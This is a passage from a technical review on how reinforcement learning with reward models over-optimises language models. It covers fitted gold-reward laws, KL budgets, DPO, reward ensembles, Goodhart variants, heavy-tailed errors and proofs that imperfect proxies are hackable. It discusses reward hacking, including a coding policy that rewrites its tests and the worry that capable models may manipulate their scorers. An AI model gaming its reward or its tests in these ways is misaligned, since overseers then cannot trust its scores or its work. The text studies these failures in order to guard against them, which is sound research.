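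On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised Pass@1 but never Pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model could sometimes solve, raised Pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model had almost always failed. The largest gain from well-chosen training problems was 42%. A related test changed the setting of the problems, for instance from a zoo to a school. RL carried skills over to a new setting if that setting had made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it had made up 0.1% or less.

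These results suggest that each side has studied tasks at a different distance from the pretraining data. Common maths benchmarks are close to that data, so RL can add little coverage, while some logic puzzles lie just beyond it. However, the models are tiny, and the runs don't test what happens at ten times the compute.

A decisive version would use the same kind of problems with a larger model. The researchers would first give the starting model 100,000 attempts at each hard problem and keep the problems it never solved. Its true success rate on each of these is very probably below 0.003%. They would add these problems to a broad training set and run RL for 10 passes and for 100, with small and large groups of responses. At a success rate below 0.003%, 1,600 attempts during training would have less than a 5% chance of producing even one success on a given problem.

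If the longer run still solved many of these problems, luck could not explain it, and the model must have built on what it learned from other problems. The researchers could then search the starting model's responses to every problem for the strategies behind the new solutions. If they found those strategies, RL would have carried them over to new problems, as in the theory of Cheng and colleagues. If they didn't, RL had probably added something. If the longer run solved almost none of these problems, the starting model's coverage would be a sound limit for forecasts of runs that long.

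## Estimating how far a reward model can be optimised

The forecasts described so far predict a score. When that score comes from a reward model, the developer also has to estimate how far the policy can move from its starting point before a higher score no longer indicates better responses. The usual method comes from Gao and colleagues, who used an experiment with a gold reward model to derive two formulas for the rise and fall of the gold reward.

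### The experiment behind the two laws

In that experiment, the team used the gold model instead of human judges to label pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained the smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and kept another 10,000 for testing.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways. One was RL, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-N*, which samples N responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's parameters, but the responses it keeps still have a different distribution from those the model normally writes. The divergence is approximately

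KL = ln N − (N − 1) / N

which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for N = 60,000.

The gold reward can jump around on a single question. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher (0.90, compared with 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55. Averaged over many questions, however, the gold reward followed a smooth curve:

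Best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

RL: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted constant α reflects how much the policy gains at first, and β reflects how quickly further drift erodes the gain. Both constants depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

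The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and its forecast held when tested up to N = 60,000. This was a real prediction, but a modest extrapolation, because a 60-fold increase in N raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, a factor of 1.3.

The RL formula had an easier test, because the team had already seen whole curves when choosing it. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and compared it with the rest. The formula also can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes the slope, but that version extrapolated much worse. No formula described the proxy reward well, and the fitted curves consistently underestimated it at high KL.

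### Where the gold reward peaks

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α / (2β)

and its height is α² / (4β). For RL the slope is α − β × ln d − β, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, ln d* equals α/β − 1, so the bracket in the RL law reduces to β and the gain is βd*. The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.72 times d*. Since KL divergence is the square of d, a run has lost all its gain when its KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

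Suppose an RL run has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The peak is then at d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4.48² ≈ 20 nats, and its height is 0.2 × 4.48 ≈ 0.90.

| KL (nats) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1.00 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 8.94 | 12.18 |
| Gain in gold reward | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. It would be at 35 nats if β were 0.18, but at 13 nats if β were 0.22. However, the curve is fairly flat near the top, so a small error in β reduces the gain only slightly. If β is actually 0.22 and the developer stops at 20 nats, the gain is 0.76 instead of the maximum of 0.79.

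### Why early measurements mislead

Take two reward models, both with α = 0.6 under best-of-N. One has β = 0.06 and the other β = 0.20.

| d | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples needed (N) | 2 to 3 | about 25 | about 22,000 |
| Gain with β = 0.06 | 0.285 | 0.765 | 1.26 |
| Gain with β = 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |

At d = 0.5, the gains differ by 0.035. If individual gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, an average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of about 0.03, so the developer could easily miss the difference. By d = 3, one reward model has produced a large improvement and the other has produced none.

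A similar problem arises in RL. When d = 1, ln d is zero, so the gain equals α for any value of β. Measurements near 1 nat are therefore almost useless for predicting when the gain will peak.

Both laws assume a single peak, so a developer who sees the gold reward fall would conclude that the best point has passed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers theoretical support for this with a theorem that, as N grows, the average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point from one sample of responses with both proxy and true scores.

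The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose experts approve only of responses whose proxy score is between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.95th. They would approve of 20% of responses at N = 1, 2% at N = 10, 47% at N = 1,000 and 0.7% at N = 10,000. The conclusion holds if true quality rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. That may fairly describe an average over many prompts, but it wasn't true of the riddle.

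Developers can also select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N samples each response with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward), so a small λ reduces the advantage of the top score. The benefit may be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the method on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions to choose from. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding breaking safety constraints.

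### What moved the peak

In the RL runs of Gao and colleagues, α was nearly the same for every proxy reward model, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest fall in β changes it substantially. With α = 0.5, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

More preference data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference, while four times as many different comparisons gave a much better result.

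Policy size mattered less than the team expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. The larger policy gained less because it started with a higher gold reward. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

Later work suggests that developers shouldn't reuse one model's KL budget for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the KL penalty with a reward for entropy and trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at a similar KL divergence.

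Developers also cannot apply a KL budget from best-of-N to RL. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL to reach the same gold reward, and could also use more before quality began to fall. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy reward, although RL reached a higher peak gold reward.

Surprisingly, a stronger KL penalty did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping training early would. The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. In its experiments, gradually weakening the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed. Resetting the reference policy, so that the penalty measured drift from a more recent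 version of the model, worked better still.

Developers can also replace the reward model as the policy moves. If they split a total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the RL law gives a gain of (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) per round. Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

In the example above, four rounds would add 0.2 × 4.48 × ln 4 = 1.24 to the original gain of 0.90. This assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

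Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and most methods improved less after the third round. Training each reward model on the preference data from all rounds so far worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

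### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Wang and colleagues note that the same rise and fall appears in training methods with no separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each pair, it minimises

−ln σ(τ × [ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where w is the preferred response, l is the rejected one, π and π₀ are their probabilities under the current and starting policies, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls when the policy favours w over l more strongly than the starting policy did. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

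Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of τ and asked GPT-4 whether each model's summaries were better than those in the dataset. The win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When τ was small, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

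The RL law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula to extrapolate. Both formulas must fail at large enough KL, where they give win rates below zero.

Model size had a large effect in DPO. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model degraded less. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of policy size in RL, because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is in effect a larger reward model too.

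This happens because the loss doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to unrated responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy is equally likely to write A and B. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. The loss is lowest when the policy gives A and B equal probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve that, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which make the policy write C almost every time. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to responses outside the data.

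Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was clearly related to the win rate, so developers who use these methods still need someone to judge the responses.

### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make any one model's mistakes harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The invented scores below show how the three methods differ when one reward model badly overrates a flawed response.

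| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Flawed | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

The mean favours the flawed response, while the two cautious methods favour the sound one.

With best-of-N up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model. The gain was about 75% when 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between people. The cautious methods showed no over-optimisation in either case, but averaging the ensemble's rewards led to it when the labels were noisy. In RL, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the final gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the reward.

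Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preferences. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more on responses chosen by best-of-N, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

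Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. On the summarisation task, a larger reward model preferred the summaries they selected to the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. But pretraining a model five times takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers, or a single reward model made by averaging the parameters of several. These usually start from one pretrained model, so their members are likely to share more mistakes.

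Even the most varied ensembles shared weaknesses. After RL for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was rewarded for quality, and became short and vague when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues think that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases, but that far from the training data all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

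Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on this. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as having

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by all the rest.

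Disagreement between the judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. The developer needs outside evidence of quality to tell these cases apart.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of weighting five judges when choosing among 32 answers to maths problems. Averaging the five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one judge, and no other scheme clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this result may not hold for stronger models.

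### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

The smaller of ln M and K sets the limit, so increasing only the larger one doesn't help. Improvement requires both enough data to tell which responses are better and enough KL for the policy to move towards them.

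The proof uses a simple model in which each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy is chosen independently of the rewards, so its expected gain is zero.

The limit from K comes from the cost of reaching rare responses. High rewards lie in the tail of the normal distribution, where the starting policy seldom goes. For any positive number t, a policy with a budget of K can gain at most

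K/t + t × s²/2

This is smallest when t = √(2K)/s, which gives a maximum gain of s × √(2K).

M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The best of m independent normal draws lies at most about s × √(2 ln m) above the average, so the maximum gain is s × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

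To show that a policy can come close to these limits, the team compares every pair among about √(2M) responses to rank them all. The policy then picks the best relevant response, or the best of a random subset if its budget is small. The gain is about s × √(2 × min(K, ln(p√(2M)))) when both the budget and the amount of relevant data are large. Because ln √M is half of ln M, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most about √2.

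A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores. The team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-N to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy.

For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Lines in √M and M accounted for 80.3% and 57.1%, so the data clearly rule them out. A line in ln M did practically as well as √(ln M), at 99.0%, and fit very slightly better with noisy labels. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the two larger proxies.

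The choice of line matters for a developer deciding whether to buy more data, although returns diminish sharply on both. If going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raised the peak by 1 unit, going on to 30 million would add 0.59 units on the √(ln M) line and 0.74 on the ln M line.

Under the proposed rule, the budget K should grow like ln(pM). With M = 300,000, this gives 12.6 nats if p = 1 and 8.0 nats if p = 0.01. Nobody can measure p directly, because it is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats according to the upper limit, or about half that according to the construction.

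The fits tested the height of the peak but did not test whether the best budget grew with ln M. The team used best-of-N and *exponential tilting*, which weights each sampled response in proportion to the exponential of its proxy reward. Both methods only choose among responses the starting policy has already written. With 8,192 samples, best-of-N reaches about 8 nats, and reaching 20 would take more than a billion samples. The RL runs by Coste and colleagues sometimes exceeded 150 nats. The team leaves policy training and human preferences to future work, so there is little basis yet for using ln(pM) as the budget for a long RL run.

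### Setting a KL budget

For RL, a more direct approach is to measure the curve in a pilot run. The developer saves the policy at several KL divergences and has people or a stronger judge score its responses. The judge should not have been trained on the same preference data as the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a judge that was not trained on that data and found over-optimisation that their usual judge had missed.

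Dividing the RL law by d gives

R / d = α − β × ln d

so plotting R/d against ln d should give a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. Suppose the gain is 0.72 at 4 nats and 0.84 at 9 nats. The values of R/d are 0.36 and 0.28, which give β = 0.2, α = 0.5 and a peak at about 20 nats. If sampling error had raised the second gain to 0.87, the estimated peak would have moved to about 35 nats. Two points are clearly too few, and a developer should also repeat the fit without the last point to see how far the peak moves.

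When the estimates range from 20 to 35 nats, the lower figure is the safer budget. In the earlier example, stopping at a quarter of the best KL divergence loses 15% of the gain, while going to four times the best value loses 38%. The developer can then convert the budget into training steps. Without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so a run that reaches 5 nats at step 1,000 should reach 20 at about step 2,000. A new reward model, algorithm or starting policy requires a new pilot. The budget limits only the average drift, so a policy can still learn a harmful behaviour at a low KL divergence.

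## Why a policy far from its start can defeat a curve fitted near it

A KL budget rests on the idea that a proxy reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts away from the kinds of response the reward model learned from. Training makes this worse because it favours the highest-scoring responses, including any that the reward model overrates.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length x, measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and equals x − 0.1x². The reward model's score is x, so longer answers always score higher. The starting policy's answer lengths follow a normal distribution, which gives score and quality a correlation of 0.99 among its answers. Training then shifts all the lengths upwards.

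| Shift in length | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Gain in true reward | 0.475 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 |

Up to 0.5 nats, a straight line fits the true reward well. Extended to a shift of 10, the line predicts a gain of about 9, but the real gain is zero. The true gain is d × (1.41 − 0.2 × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same form as the best-of-N law of Gao and colleagues. The true reward rises and then falls because the relationship between score and quality curves slightly, which can't be seen near the start.

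Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), hacked responses appear as outliers in the reward model's internal representation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares several patterns of error and finds that mistakes about the highest-quality responses cause most of the harm. With such mistakes, the policy's win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and collapse at a larger one.

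True reward can also fall while the policy is still close to its start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example with two proxies, each of which overrates some output by as much as 0.9. One overrates rare, poor outputs, and as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40. The other makes its worst mistake on an output that the starting policy already produces often, and the true reward falls from the beginning. A KL budget would not help with the second proxy, but checking a few ordinary responses would probably reveal its error.

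### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can separate it from the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to play better, but selecting the tallest candidates also selects people whose height overstates how well they play.

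*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The answers that grew too long are an example.

In *causal* Goodhart, an action changes the measure without affecting the goal. A teacher who alters recorded marks raises the average without improving what students learn. Similarly, a coding policy that rewrites its tests can pass them without improving its code.

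In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

Gao and colleagues think extremal effects caused most of the decline in their gold reward. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately. They warn that their fitted laws may not hold for models capable of doing so.

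### Noise alone produces only a gap

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error that is independent of it, and that both follow normal distributions across the starting policy's responses. When selection raises the proxy reward, the expected gain in true reward is

true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

If the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variance, a proxy gain of 4 means an expected true gain of 4 × 1/2 = 2. The other 2 is favourable error. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, the expected true gain is 4 × 1/4 = 1.

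True reward rises by the same fraction of every proxy gain, so it never falls. If both variances are 1 and the policy achieves each proxy gain with the least possible KL divergence, the proxy gain is 2d and the true gain is d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. At 4 nats the gains are 4 and 2, and at 16 nats they are 8 and 4. A developer could measure the fraction early in the run and apply it to the rest of the forecast.

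A fall in true reward must therefore have another cause. The error may have a different distribution, it may depend on the true reward, or the relationship between proxy and true reward may change as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the slopes of their proxy and gold curves to noise. According to their formula, training new reward models during the run reduces the later decline but not the loss from noise.

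### When a few responses get enormous scores

A normal distribution has *light tails*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls very quickly. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if errors above x occur with probability 1/x³, one response in a million has an error above 100.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but occasionally writes a response with an extremely high proxy reward. The table shows how this works for the 1/x³ distribution.

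| Errors the policy seeks | Frequency at the start | Frequency after training | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10⁶ | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

The proxy gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true reward has light tails, a policy this close to its start can hardly change the true reward. For example, if the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats allows it to rise by at most about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, although the true reward only fails to improve and does not necessarily fall.

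They also analyse a simpler form of optimisation that keeps only responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. Suppose 10% of responses have a true reward of 5 and the rest have 0. The proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error that is always at least 1 and has the same 1/x³ tail.

| Threshold | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
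| Average true reward | 0.50 | 3.75 | 4.80 | 2.35 | 1.04 | 0.57 |

A high score usually means a good response at moderate thresholds but a huge error at very high ones, where the average returns towards 0.50. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

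With light tails, by contrast, gradually removing the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues prove this for the case where the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

Several of the assumptions suit language models. The theorem about small KL requires that the reward depend only on the finished text, as it usually does in RLHF, and it does not require independence. However, it shows only that the bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL. They think the danger is greater when developers hold KL at a target value, because the policy can then get more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme and its other responses worse.

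The theorem doesn't apply to a reward with an upper limit, such as 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Developers can also cap a reward model's scores, but a cap can do harm where extreme results matter. A share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, a model with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Scores were roughly normally distributed for the Llama responses and for the OpenAssistant model on random text, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous.

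They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model. This is good evidence that a policy can't reach enormous Starling scores with only a small KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

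Later work suggests that optimisation itself can create heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) attacked a reward model by optimising directly over tokens. With a KL penalty, the scores developed heavier tails, and the gold reward rose and then fell. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can penalise large increases in probability more heavily, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. Samples from the starting policy may therefore understate how heavy the tails become under optimisation.

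### When the error depends on quality

Heavy tails can't explain every decline in true reward. If the error is independent of the true reward, and the policy favours responses purely according to their proxy reward, the average true reward can't fall below its starting level, however heavy the tails are. For any given error, a better response has a higher proxy reward, so selection can only raise the average or leave it unchanged.

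Real runs do fall below that level. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward dropped from 16.37 to 9.16. RL can damage a model in ways unrelated to the proxy, but a drop of this size suggests that the responses with the largest errors were also worse than average. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so they likewise think that dependence between error and quality best explains the decline Gao and colleagues saw.

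Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can cause a decline in true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 are scored with a random error whose standard deviation is 2, and all others are scored exactly. As the score threshold rises from 1 to 4, the average true reward of the responses above it drops from about 0.74 to 0.32, because most high scores now belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors. At still higher thresholds the average recovers and approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, but they are right that it doesn't grow without limit.

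Other errors in the proxy reward cause a plateau. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines a poor response whose proxy reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best response. For example, if the average is 0.2 and the poor and best responses score 0.5 and 1, then training can push the policy towards the poor response and leave it there for a long time. This isn't reward hacking, because the proxy still ranks the best response first, and the policy may eventually move on. A developer who sees only the scores could easily mistake the plateau for the model's ceiling.

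The model of preference data by Aouad and colleagues also predicts a plateau, because in that model choosing a response outside the data does no harm. That assumption is too optimistic when the reward model systematically overrates bad responses.

### When the policy reaches a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that does not depend on noise. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The average reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the achievable policies form a solid shape with flat faces. The proxy and true rewards each point in a fixed direction, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree.

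Suppose an answer of limited length gives a share f of its space to facts, a share c to compliments, and the rest to filler. The true reward is 2f + c, but the proxy is f + 2c. The gradients of the two rewards are about 37 degrees apart. Training moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| | Facts | Compliments | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
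| No filler left | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

While there is filler to replace, the policy can add both facts and compliments, so the proxy and the true reward both rise. Once the filler is gone, adding compliments means removing facts. The policy has reached a face of the shape and must move along it, which raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Measurements from the first stage would fit a straight line perfectly and would not show that the true reward later falls.

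Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. The developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

Distance here is the straight-line distance between two sets of frequencies, not KL divergence. In the example, sin θ is 0.6 and the proxy vector has length √5, so the limit is 1.34. The proxy gain per unit of distance falls from 2.24 before the policy reaches the boundary to 0.71 after it, which is below the limit, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true reward is 1.35. The rule would have stopped training at the same point even if the proxy had been perfect, missing the gain from 1.65 to 2.

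The team tested the theory on grid worlds and other small artificial environments, with pairs of reward functions drawn at random. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it sacrificed 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% does not estimate how often true reward will fall when language models are trained, because their reward models are not drawn at random.

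The geometry carries over to language models better than the rule does. Length limits and trade-offs between helpful qualities restrict what a response can contain. But applying the rule requires the frequencies of an astronomical number of possible responses, and training a neural network does not necessarily change those frequencies along the steepest path. The developer also has to know θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the assumed limit. Still, the theory suggests checking quality more closely when the proxy starts gaining less for each unit of movement, because the policy may then be sliding along a boundary.

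### Why no proxy is safe for every policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an imperfect proxy could be completely safe. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it earns less true reward.

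The safe case fails once the robot can randomise its actions. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and cleans nothing else gets an expected reward of 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen gets a proxy reward of only 0.5 but a true reward of 1.5. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

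Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of possible policies includes all small variations in probability, a proxy can be hacked unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. The same holds when the set is limited to policies that already score well on the proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects an earlier finding that an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. It adds the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse them or score them equally, so no proxy is both useful and imperfect.

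Language models sample tokens, and training changes the probabilities slightly, so the impossibility result is the relevant one. Any reward model that doesn't rank policies perfectly is hackable in this sense. But the definition covers every pair of policies, including many that training would never reach. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict a decline, a plateau or even a large gap in a particular run.

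### Charging more for rare responses

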